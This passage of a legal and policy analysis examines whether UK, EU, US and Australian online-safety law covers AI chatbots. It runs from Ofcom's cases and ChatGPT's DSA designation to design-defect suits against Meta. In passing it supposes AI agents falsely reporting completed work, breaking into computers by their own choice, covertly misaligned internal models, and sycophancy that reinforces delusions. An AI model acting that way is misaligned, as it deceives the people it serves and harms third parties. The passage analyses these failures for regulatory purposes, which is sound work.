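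The second investigation concerns Novi, whose site Joi.com offers AI companions. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026) reports that the site has a monthly audience of nearly 6.5 million people worldwide, including between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK. Ofcom opened its *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026) on 15 January to examine whether the company used highly effective age checks to keep children from pornography and whether it assessed children's access. Ofcom cites sections from the part of the Act on user-to-user and search services, which suggests that it doesn't see Joi.com as merely a private conversation. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced investigation into Novi* (2026) lists no further steps since the case opened.

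Neither case involves an alignment failure in any strong sense. Grok's users asked for the images and the model supplied them, which is misuse made easy by weak safeguards. Novi's alleged failure was in controlling who could access the service, and it could have faced the same allegation even if its companion chatbot had behaved perfectly.

### What Parliament has done since

Ministers accepted Ofcom's account of the law. In a March letter to a fellow peer, Hanson and Levitt (2026), two government ministers in the House of Lords, acknowledged the Online Safety Act's "uneven application to generative AI services" and proposed giving the Secretary of State the power to extend it to the remaining chatbots by regulation. On 18 March, the Lords voted for a tougher measure that would make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal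 to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government preferred to extend the Act.

Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives ministers a power they can use to amend almost any provision of the Online Safety Act. It defines an "AI service" as any internet service capable of generating AI content, "no matter what proportion" of the content on it is AI-generated. Regulations under this power could require these services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, report child abuse material and pay Ofcom's fees. They could also give Ofcom its usual powers to demand information and impose fines, and could cover companies based abroad.

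But so far only the power to make regulations is in force. Ministers must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they lay draft regulations first. As of early December, the Online Safety Act still imposes no duties on providers for a chatbot that talks to one person, doesn't search and can't produce pornography.

Ministers' power is also limited to illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. The duties named for extension to chatbots cover illegal content, but not legal content that is harmful to children, such as material encouraging eating disorders.

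Rules for one-to-one chatbots may instead come through Part 3 of the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, *Online safety etc*. It requires the Secretary of State to make whatever regulations seem appropriate after a national consultation on growing up online, which opened in March. The government has since said it will raise the minimum age for social media to 16. How far the new rules will cover chatbots depends on regulations that aren't yet in force.

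The latest codes of practice also do little to govern chatbots. On 16 November the government laid before Parliament a new code, on technology that proactively looks for illegal material, and amendments to four existing codes. The minister's statement, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), lists the main measures. Services should compare images with a database of known child abuse and terrorist material, search for uncatalogued child abuse images, ban users who generate or share such material, and remove suspected illegal content from children's feeds. Parliament has 40 days to object, and the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them, so they can't apply before January 2027.

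These measures suit a platform that stores and circulates files. Checking images against a database of known ones can't detect an image that a model has just made, although searching for uncatalogued images might once somebody posts it. Neither method helps with a conversation, and the minister's statement doesn't mention chatbots.

### Failures that fit no category

Even if ministers bring every chatbot under the Act, its duties will still apply to listed kinds of content, which Parliament chose with human authors in mind.

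On a strict reading of the Online Safety Act, chatbot output that helps an adult plan suicide might not be illegal content. Encouraging or assisting suicide is a priority offence, but it requires intent. When a company decides whether a bot's output amounts to an offence, it must consider the state of mind of whoever may be assumed to control the bot. If a model's safeguards weaken over the course of 300 messages, there may be no such person who intended to encourage or assist suicide.

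The children's duties avoid this difficulty because material that promotes suicide counts as harmful whatever anyone intended, but the new power leaves those duties out. Ministers can still solve the problem, because the power expressly lets them rewrite the Act's provisions on bots. A sensible draft would replace the test of mental state with a test of the output's likely effects.

Sycophancy fits much less well. Telling an adult that his neighbours really are spying on him is not a crime. The Act also has no general duty covering content that is legal but harmful to adults, because ministers dropped it from the bill in 2022 after free-speech objections. For a child, the residual category might apply. Ofcom has already included content that promotes hopelessness and despair in that category, and a chatbot that keeps agreeing with a 15-year-old that nothing will get better produces very similar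 content.

The larger difficulty is that the law focuses on individual pieces of content. A moderator can decide whether a post belongs to a prohibited category, but a sycophantic chatbot may do harm through the cumulative effect of several hundred kind replies, none of them objectionable on its own. A risk assessment could in principle address this, because it considers how a service works as well as what appears on it. However, the assessment still has to identify a risk from a listed category of content.

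Ofcom's *Call for evidence* (2026) invited proposals for changes to the list of the kinds of content that the Act treats as most harmful to children, as part of a review due to report by 26 October. It sought evidence of physical or psychological harm from content on user-to-user and search services. An addition to the list could therefore be important for companion platforms and still not apply to a one-to-one chatbot.

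The Act does not cover deception about completed work. If a coding agent falsely reports that it has repaired a database, the nearest offences are fraud and unfair trading. Fraud requires a dishonest person, and Parliament excluded unfair-trading offences from the Act's definition of illegal content, presumably because other regulators deal with them. The Act also defines harm as physical or psychological, which leaves out wasted time and lost money. The new power lets ministers amend nearly everything else, but it expressly excludes that definition.

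An agent that breaks into another company's computers does something that would be a crime if a person did it deliberately. But hacking offences aren't on the priority list, and the Act mainly regulates content rather than actions. The second limb of the new power comes closer, because it covers AI services that people use to commit or facilitate priority offences, whether or not content is involved. It would fit a fraudster who uses an agent to target pensioners. It fits poorly when the user asked for something innocent and the agent chose the illegal means itself. The power also requires harm to an individual, so harm to a hacked company doesn't count. Adding computer misuse to the priority list would help where a user deliberately uses an agent to commit the offence, but not where the agent chose the illegal means itself.

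A covertly misaligned model in internal use fits duty-of-care statutes even less well than a one-to-one chatbot does, because it has no public users. Ministers would need a different kind of law to govern it, such as one that creates powers to inspect AI developers.

### Whether the Act has worked on social media

The case for extending a duty of care to chatbots depends partly on what the duty has achieved on the services Parliament wrote it for. Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026) compares two surveys of children, one from March and April 2025, before the children's duties began, and one from November and December, four months after. The share of 11- to 17-year-olds who recalled seeing at least one kind of harmful content in the previous four weeks was 70% in the first survey and 73% in the second. The share who had seen the most serious kinds, such as pornography or the promotion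 of suicide, was 30% before and 31% after. Reports of bullying content rose from 58% to 62%.

One result does suggest some improvement. When children were asked simply whether they had seen something inappropriate that upset or frightened them, 24% said yes, down from 29%. Ofcom thinks this may reflect a fall in the most egregious material. All these figures depend on children's memories, there is no comparison group of similar children without the Act, and four months is a short trial. Still, if the duties had sharply reduced the harmful content children see, some sign of it ought to have appeared.

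The share of children with social media profiles who said a service had asked them to prove their age rose from 41% to 51%, and of those asked, far more faced a check stronger than typing in a birth date. So companies changed something a regulator can easily verify, but children's exposure stayed about the same.

On 3 November 2026, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked four people who had helped create the Online Safety Act about the problem. The chair, Baroness Keeley, said a recent Ofcom report had found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the duties began. In the uncorrected transcript, *The Online Safety Act* (2026), three of the answers differ from one another.

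Jeremy Wright, the responsible minister when the government proposed the Act, defended its structure. He argued that online harms keep multiplying, so a flat figure may mean the Act is keeping pace with a worsening problem. That could be true, but it is nearly impossible to test and could be used to excuse almost any result. His stronger argument is that the Act allows "more action than the regulator is prepared to take".

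Lorna Woods, the law professor whose work with Will Perrin supplied the duty-of-care model, had assumed that Ofcom would go further without explicit instructions. Instead, its codes concentrate on what the Act specifically mentions, above all takedown systems and age checks. She thinks it is early to judge the regime, because the codes took time to arrive and enforcement has barely begun. She warned that replacing it now would discourage companies from complying.

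Damian Collins, who chaired Parliament's scrutiny of the draft bill, blamed Ofcom's interpretation of the Act. Ofcom had told the committee that the Act does not require platforms to look for illegal content proactively. Collins thinks it clearly does, because it requires them to prevent people from encountering such content. He contrasted the Act with Canada's new Safe Social Media Act, a bill that explicitly rules out such an obligation.

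Woods's explanation matters most for chatbots. She and Wright favoured a general duty because lists go out of date, and generative AI has dated online-safety lists especially quickly. But if the regulator acts mainly on what the statute spells out, a general duty alone will not lead it to address sycophancy. Legislators will have to name sycophancy, or something like it, in the law. California did roughly that with the clause on excessive flattery in Adam's Law.

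### The American and Australian versions

The Kids Online Safety Act, which Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn first introduced in the US Congress in 2022, would require platforms to take reasonable care in creating and using any design feature to prevent foreseeable harms to minors from a list that includes eating disorders, suicidal behaviour and compulsive use. Because the duty applies to design, nobody has to identify a bad piece of content, which makes the bill a better match than the British scheme for a product that has learned to hold people's attention. But the bill covers social platforms, online games, messaging apps and video streaming, so a one-to-one chatbot would probably not be covered, much as in Britain.

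The Senate passed the bill 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House let it lapse. Its sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025. A version House Republicans proposed that December left out the duty of care, the central idea of the Senate bill, and would have required platforms to have reasonable policies and procedures instead.

Other proposals would regulate AI directly. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people and governments sue developers in federal court for failing to take reasonable care in design, among other grounds. In December 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn outlined a broader AI bill that would require developers to prevent and reduce foreseeable harm to users. That duty isn't limited to listed types of content or to services with sharing or search features, so it could cover sycophancy towards adults, which the Online Safety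 Act can't. But it protects users, and a company whose systems an AI agent has broken into may not be a user.

Australia's government promised a "digital duty of care" in November 2024 and consulted on its design a year later. The duty would require platforms to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, whereas existing law mostly lets a regulator order the removal of particular material. Australia already has industry codes that apply to chatbots. Its online-safety regulator registered them in 2025, and since March 2026 they have required AI companion services to keep children out of sexual conversations and conversations that encourage self-harm. The codes cover the one-to-one exchanges that British law misses, but they too regulate kinds of content, so a companion that is merely possessive or flattering can comply with them.

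### Vagueness and free speech

Civil liberties groups have opposed the Kids Online Safety Act for years, arguing that nobody can say in advance what "reasonable care" to prevent anxiety or depression requires. They expect companies facing penalties to remove anything risky, including the frank discussion of sexuality or self-harm that some teenagers badly need. The Ninth Circuit's decision on California's design code strengthens this argument in the United States, since the judges found "materially detrimental" too vague to enforce.

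Overcautious chatbot developers harm users in a different way from overcautious platforms, which delete posts. Such developers train their models to end the conversation or recite a helpline number whenever a user mentions despair, which leaves a lonely person without the only listener available late at night. A duty against sycophancy would also require someone to decide when agreement becomes excessive, and few people would want a regulator to judge whether a chatbot should have contradicted a user's religion or his low opinion of his brother.

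Supporters of duty-of-care statutes reply that negligence law has relied on "reasonable care" for a century without silencing particular speakers. This is only partly convincing, because negligence courts, like the family courts in the Ninth Circuit's comparison, judge individual cases after the fact. A better answer is to aim the duty at design and define harm narrowly, as the sponsors of the Kids Online Safety Act have tried to do. They also specified that a platform need not stop a minor from deliberately searching for something.

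Britain deals with vagueness through Ofcom's codes, which tell companies what will satisfy the duty. This works, but it brings back the detailed lists that a general duty was meant to avoid. Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, objected to bringing chatbots into the Online Safety Act because they would need tailored rules, which would complicate legislation he already considers too prescriptive. A critic quoted in Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* objected that ministers were taking overly broad powers. The scheme can fairly be criticised both for being too detailed and for leaving too much to ministers.

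A code could require developers to measure how often their models give sycophantic replies on a test such as *DelusionEval*, publish the rate and reduce it. This may be a way to tell companies what the regulator expects without anyone having to judge individual replies. Developers would train their models to do well on the test, so Ofcom would need to keep some of the test conversations secret and replace them often.

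## The EU's systemic-risk duties for very large services

The EU's Digital Services Act also requires companies to assess and reduce risks. Unlike Britain's Online Safety Act, it doesn't limit this duty to listed kinds of content, and it covers harm to adults from legal material. This makes it much better suited to addressing sycophancy. But the duty applies only to platforms and search engines with a very large number of EU users. In August 2026, ChatGPT became the first chatbot in this group.

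### How the duties work

The strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population (Peers, 2026). Companies must publish their user numbers at least every six months. Once the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates a service as "very large", the company has four months to comply. The Commission is the main regulator for very large services, while national regulators supervise smaller ones.

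The company must assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) points out that the act never defines the term. The act instead lists illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and gender-based violence, along with harm to public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being.

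According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, the company must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks its assessment finds, undergo an independent audit every year, and give regulators data on demand. Researchers vetted by a regulator can also apply for internal data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

The Commission does check the quality of risk assessments. On 3 December 2026 it issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta hadn't properly analysed how likely or severe the scams were, and the risk had stayed largely unchanged through its first four annual reports. But the Commission opened the case in April 2024, so it took more than two and a half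 years to reach these findings, which Meta can still contest. OpenAI will probably replace the model behind ChatGPT several times in a period that long.

### What the ChatGPT designation covers

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and the extra duties apply from January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The trade publication Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI had declared about 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to 31 March. The figure for the six months to September 2025 was 120.4 million. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* compares the new figure with 364 million for Google Search and 119 million for Bing, previously the only two services in the category.

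In its very short published reasoning, the Commission argues that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to prompts "including by searching the web". Two days after the announcement, the media-law researcher Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, noted that the Commission had not published the decision, which leaves room for disagreement about how much of ChatGPT the decision covers.

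Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, draws on Politico's reporting to describe a narrow designation. The act should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to list the candidates in a local election, but may not apply when the user then discusses with it whom to vote for. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, read the designation more broadly. They see no sign that the decision separates ChatGPT's functions, and they note that a company must also assess its service's "related systems", which could include the chat function. The news service MLex reports that members of the European Parliament have asked the Commission whether search and conversation are one service or two.

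The broader reading is more workable. ChatGPT automatically determines when to search, and *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites a figure of 46% of queries. A risk assessment that excluded answers drawn from the model's training would cover only scattered parts of the same conversation. British law holds Ofcom to roughly that division, but the phrase "related systems" allows the Commission to avoid it.

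### Search engine, hosting service or neither

The dispute over ChatGPT's classification arises because the Digital Services Act regulates intermediaries, which carry, temporarily copy or store information for other people. A hosting service stores information at a user's request, and an online platform is a hosting service that also spreads it to the public. The act treats search engines as intermediaries too, but it doesn't say which kind.

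Philipp Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023 that large generative models aren't hosting services, because the user only asks for the text and the model produces it. They relied on a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice that a host can lose that status by giving up its neutral position, for example by promoting what users have posted. A model that produces the text is much more deeply involved than a host that promotes it.

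Lorente and Gardhouse accept that a model's replies don't meet the definition and instead look at what users supply. ChatGPT stores people's prompts so that conversations can continue. It also stores custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that paying users build and can publish for everyone else. The argument is strong for custom GPTs, which closely resemble other user-made content on a public platform. It is weaker for prompts, because people type them to get an answer and few think of them as requests for storage.

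Classifying chatbots as search engines avoids some of this difficulty. The act's definition covers services that search "in principle, all websites" and return results "in any format", and Mast considers the Commission's decision defensible on that wording. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had already argued for this classification on the grounds that people use chatbots to find information they would once have looked up on Google.

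Lorente and Gardhouse would also count ChatGPT as a search engine when it answers from its training alone, because it retrieves knowledge that its developer took largely from the web. That reading is too broad; a model answering from its training doesn't search any websites, and the passage they cite from the EU's AI Act applies "to the extent that" a chatbot performs such searches. By February 2026 no court had interpreted the definition for generative AI. OpenAI could seek a ruling by challenging any designation of ChatGPT, as Amazon and Zalando challenged theirs.

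The label also affects liability. Stan explains that platform law generally protects companies from responsibility for what users upload, so calling ChatGPT a platform might have implied that its replies were someone else's material. Lorente and Gardhouse think the protection should cover only what users supplied, but OpenAI could have argued that it covered more.

### The case against X over Grok

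In January 2026, after Grok produced sexualised images of real people, the Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform. The case could settle what counts as a related system. It was still undecided when Vergnolle (2026) reviewed it on 3 December in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*.

None of X's first three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between the chatbot and the platform and identified three variants of Grok. She concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. If the Commission agrees, it could investigate parts of Grok that Ofcom said it could not. OpenAI would also find it harder to leave ordinary conversation out of its first risk assessment.

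The reports show another weakness of self-assessment. X treated protecting minors mostly as a matter of age checks and access, and one report classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". An auditor can compare a company's conclusions with the evidence, but may never look at a product the company left out of its assessment.

Verfassungsblog estimates that investigations under the act typically take 18 to 24 months, which would put a decision on Grok between July 2027 and January 2028. The Meta case suggests this is optimistic. The Commission has finished a case against X before, fining the company €120 million in December 2025, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. But the Grok case is easy on the merits, because nobody disputes that child abuse images are illegal. The Commission would have to prove much more in a case about flattery.

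### Which risks could cover a model's behaviour

Illegal content is the act's most familiar risk category, but it fits private conversations poorly. Hacker and colleagues read the category as requiring dissemination or amplification, whereas a chatbot writes each reply for one person. Lorente and Gardhouse concede that ChatGPT lacks social media's means of amplification, but they consider illegal material written on demand and tailored to the person asking a comparably serious risk. The category would also miss most sycophancy, which is rarely illegal.

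The well-being category is more promising. It covers "serious negative consequences" to a person's physical and mental well-being at any age. Lorente and Gardhouse apply it to a case from a New York Times investigation, in which ChatGPT reinforced a vulnerable man's delusions and encouraged him to stop his prescribed medication and take more ketamine. A tendency that the same model shows with millions of users is plausibly a systemic risk, even though a single case is not.

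The closest precedent is the European Commission's preliminary findings on the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommendations, announced in November 2026 in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. If a user keeps watching videos about sadness or weight loss, the algorithm treats this as interest and shows more of them. The Commission thinks TikTok neither assessed nor reduced this risk adequately. Its statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), mentions "vulnerable adults" as well as minors. TikTok disputes the findings.

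None of those videos has to be harmful by itself, so the Commission's reasoning could also apply to a chatbot that harms a user through several hundred agreeable replies. The analogy is imperfect because TikTok's algorithm responds to measurable signals from each user, and the company can weaken that response. A chatbot's model may have become sycophantic during training because other people approved of agreeable replies, and its developer may not know how to remove that tendency without making the model worse at something else.

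There is also a precedent for regulators addressing engagement-seeking design. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that in February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll and similar features could put users into "autopilot mode". A chatbot that ends every reply with another offer of help does something comparable, though the user must type an answer to continue.

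Persuasion at scale falls under the risk category of civic discourse and elections. A search page shows several sources and a social feed shows a mixture of opinions, but ChatGPT usually gives one confident answer, and Lorente and Gardhouse worry that people will stop comparing sources. If ChatGPT moved one in a thousand of its declared EU search users towards a particular party, it would move about 159,000 people, yet no single conversation would look wrong. Individual lawsuits are almost useless against such an effect, but a yearly assessment of the whole service might detect it. The effect would be difficult to measure because the company would need to know what users would have believed without its influence.

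The fundamental-rights category includes consumer protection, so it might cover an agent that routinely tells customers it has finished work it hasn't done, though this argument is untested. An agent that breaks into other companies' systems could raise a public-security risk if it is part of the designated service, but a break-in during a laboratory test is not obviously a risk of ChatGPT.

### Auditing a model that keeps changing

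Mast expects that checking a chatbot will differ from checking a platform or an ordinary search engine, because developers study their models largely through laboratory experiments. He thinks the checks should also consider how people in the EU use the service. Auditors need both kinds of evidence because experiments can isolate a cause, as the Oxford test of scattered distress signs did, but only data on real use can show how often such conversations happen.

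An annual audit that tests only the current model could miss short-lived problems. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. The auditor would therefore have to examine how OpenAI approves updates: which tests it runs on long conversations, what result would stop a release, and who can overrule that result. The auditor would also need to test the whole product, since memory, hidden instructions and filters can change how the same model behaves, and to find out how far users' ratings shape the model's training.

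It is unclear whether a new model counts as a feature with a "critical impact", which would require a fresh assessment before launch. If every update counts, European users may wait longer for new models, a possibility MLex raised before the designation. If updates don't count, OpenAI could replace the most important part of its service without reassessing anything until the following year. A sensible compromise would require a new assessment when tests show a material change in a behaviour the last assessment identified as risky.

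Outside researchers could supply some of the missing evidence. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, is already using the act's vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. The act also gives a wider group of researchers a right to publicly accessible data. This works well for public posts, but chatbot conversations are private, so research on sycophancy will depend on vetted access and on safeguards for the people whose conversations it uses.

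### Users or computing power

The EU's AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but applies it to the model itself. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). Such capabilities bring heavier duties. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities are equivalent.

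A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens needs about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, a fourteenth of the 10^25 threshold. A model with 400 billion weights and the same data needs about 3.6 × 10^25, which is well over the threshold.

| System | Digital Services Act: 45 million monthly EU users | AI Act: 10^25 training operations |
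|---|---|---|
| Popular chatbot on a frontier model | Caught if it is also a search engine or platform, as ChatGPT is | Caught |
| Popular companion app on a small model | Caught only if it has enough users and offers web search or public sharing | Not caught |
| Frontier model sold only to businesses | Not caught directly | Caught |
| Frontier model in internal use | Not caught, since it has no public users | Over the threshold, but lawyers dispute whether the duties apply before release |

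Companion apps are the most worrying gap for sycophancy. The companion site Joi.com has a worldwide audience about a seventh the size of the EU audience a service needs to count as very large under the Digital Services Act. Ten such apps with 5 million EU users each would together exceed that threshold, assuming little overlap, but none would qualify. An app that offered only private conversations wouldn't qualify at any size. *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2025) places such services in a "regulatory grey zone".

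The AI Act doesn't fill this gap, because it ties systemic risk to the most advanced models, and a small model can also be very good at keeping a lonely person talking. Hacker and colleagues criticise the act for this, since ordinary models also cause serious harm, such as the older image models that people use to make fake nudes. On their reading of the current text, a risk counts only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models. Sycophancy might fail that test, because older and smaller models are sycophantic too.

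A company over both thresholds may face only one set of checks. According to a recital in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, when a very large platform or search engine contains a general-purpose model, authorities should presume that the company has met the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. Hacker and colleagues think this can work only if the company assesses the model and the service together. Otherwise OpenAI could examine how ChatGPT selects and ranks its sources without anyone assessing how the model behaves after the search.

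When a frontier model is sold only to businesses, the AI Act applies to its developer, but the people affected by the model are its customers' users, whom the developer may never see. The Digital Services Act requires a customer that builds the model into a very large platform to assess the systemic risks that result. It requires no such assessment of what the model tells people if the customer is a bank or a small clinic.

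## Design-defect suits against social media companies

No American regulator has powers over social media like those of Ofcom or the European Commission, so much of the pressure on the companies has come through the courts. To get past Section 230, plaintiffs shifted their claims from users' posts to features the companies had built themselves, such as endless feeds and sign-up pages that accept any birth date. On this theory, Meta is liable for a defective Instagram feed much as a carmaker is liable for defective brakes, regardless of which posts appear in the feed.

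### The feature-by-feature ruling

The main precedent is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), which concerned a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. Some users believed Snap would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour, and several young people died in a crash above that speed while one of them had the filter open. The Ninth Circuit let their parents sue because Snap could have removed the filter without changing anything its users posted.

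In November 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers applied this reasoning to hundreds of suits that young people had brought against Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The companies argued that Section 230 barred all the claims, and the plaintiffs argued that it barred none. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, she rejected both positions and asked, for each alleged defect, whether the company could fix it without changing how it published users' posts. These were her main conclusions on the design claims:

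| Alleged defect | Could the claim proceed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Weak age checks and parental controls | Yes | The company could alert parents without changing what it publishes |
| No way for users to limit their own time | Yes | Users would be choosing to see less |
| Obstacles to deleting an account | Yes | Deletion does not concern anyone's posts |
| Filters that alter a child's appearance | Yes | The altered picture can do harm before anyone posts it |
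| Endless feeds and autoplay | No | The company would have to publish less |
| No default time limit or night-time block | No | The company would have to publish less |
| Algorithms that maximise engagement | No | Choosing what to show, and to whom, is a publisher's work |
| Timing of notifications | No | Section 230 protects alerts about users' posts, and the First Amendment protects the company's own |

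The ruling let the suits proceed but excluded infinite scroll, their best-known target. Most of the surviving claims concerned how children join a service and how they leave it. Some of the distinctions are thin. For example, plaintiffs could claim that Instagram gave users no way to limit their own time, but not that it failed to limit their time by default. Gonzalez Rogers later contradicted this by listing the lack of default limits among the surviving defects.

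The judge let the failure-to-warn claims proceed more broadly, for every alleged defect, because a company can warn users that an endless feed is habit-forming without changing the feed.

The companies' second defence was that strict liability applies to products, and they provide services. The Third Restatement of Torts, a summary of American law that many courts follow, defines a product as tangible property, plus other things that people distribute and use in a sufficiently similar way. Ideas don't count as products. In a 1991 case brought by readers who fell seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide, the Ninth Circuit held that the physical book could be a product but the advice in it was not.

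Gonzalez Rogers compared individual functions of Instagram and TikTok with physical objects rather than classifying either platform as a whole. She reasoned that parental controls resemble the safety locks on medicine bottles and that tools for limiting screen time resemble timers and alarms, so both could be parts of a product. Dividing the platforms into features therefore helped the plaintiffs against both Section 230 and the argument that the platforms are services rather than products.

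In the commentary *Court Dismisses School Districts' Lawsuits Over Social Media "Addiction"*, legal scholar Goldman (2024) "vigorously" disagreed with this ruling and a similar one in state court, and doubted that they would survive appeal. One reason for doubt is that an endless feed with no posts in it wouldn't addict anyone, so the design and the posts cause harm together. Gonzalez Rogers answered that Section 230 applies only when the duty the company allegedly broke is a publisher's duty, not whenever someone's post was a necessary part of what happened. That reading is defensible, but it leaves a lot of room for disagreement about how to describe the duty.

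### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

Plaintiffs did better in California's state courts. In October 2023, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles ruled that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment blocked claims that the companies had designed their platforms to addict young people, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Addiction Suits Go On in California State Court* (2023). The ruling allowed a Los Angeles jury to consider claims about infinite scroll.

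A 20-year-old woman whom the court identified as K.G.M. brought the first of these suits to reach a verdict. She said she had used the platforms compulsively from the age of six. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* lists the features she blamed: infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications, algorithmic recommendations and beauty filters. She alleged that compulsive use had led to anxiety, depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial.

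The trial lasted five weeks, and the defendants objected repeatedly when questions strayed towards content. EPIC's *Jury Finds Meta and Google Negligent in Landmark Social Media Addiction Case* argues that the evidence showed the companies designed features to be addictive and kept them despite knowing they harmed users. EPIC has long wanted courts to treat platforms as products, but the jury evidently took a similar view of the companies' conduct.

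In March 2026, jurors found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. They awarded her $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Her case was based partly on failure to warn of the platforms' risks, according to Mealey's *Challenges To $6M Verdict Rejected In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). Because negligence concerns a company's conduct, the verdict does not settle whether Instagram is a product.

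Kuhl refused on 9 June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. According to The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026), she said that Section 230 does not address the companies' own design choices and that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026) reports that she also found ample evidence for the punitive damages. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, and Google said YouTube would appeal as well.

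The $6 million award is tiny for companies of this size, but thousands of similar suits are pending, including 2,400 in the federal litigation (The Next Web, *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230*, 2026). If each of those 2,400 plaintiffs won the same amount, the companies would owe $14.4 billion. Many would lose or settle for less, but a first verdict lets both sides start estimating what the remaining suits are worth.

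### New Mexico v. Meta

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. The New Mexico Department of Justice told legislators that the state chose not to sue Meta as a publisher and instead targeted its conduct in "designing and maintaining its products". A jury then decided one claim and a judge decided the other.

The jury considered whether Meta had misled people about the risks of its platforms, in breach of the state's consumer protection law, the Unfair Practices Act. To count the violations, jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 had used a platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or would have stayed away if it had. They settled on 75,000 and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 to each, for a total of $375 million. Instagram averaged about 180,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state, so the jury's figure is equivalent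 to about two in five of them. NPR's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* reported that the jury had found Meta knowingly harmed children's mental health, but the penalty was based on how many young users Meta had misled, not on how many had become ill.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided the nuisance claim himself after a second trial in May. His ruling of 6 August, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), adopts a comparison from Meta's lawyers, who wanted to limit what he could order. They said a court can make a polluting factory stop its emissions and clean up, but can't close it or interfere with what it makes. Biedscheid agreed, and treated the platforms as the factory, posts and advertisements as its output, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as the pollution.

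Public nuisance requires interference with a right that everyone shares, but a teenager's depression primarily harms the teenager. Biedscheid found the required public interference in the effects on schools, hospitals and the police. Teachers described constantly competing with phones for pupils' attention, and a psychiatrist described children sleeping in emergency-room hallways until a psychiatric bed became free. Biedscheid concluded that Meta was one substantial cause of these burdens among several.

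Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening. The state had asked for $3.7 billion (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*). He rejected the state's 15-year plan because a nuisance order can address only harm that exists now or is highly probable. According to IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site*, the jury's penalty punishes past misconduct, while the fund resembles payment for an environmental clean-up.

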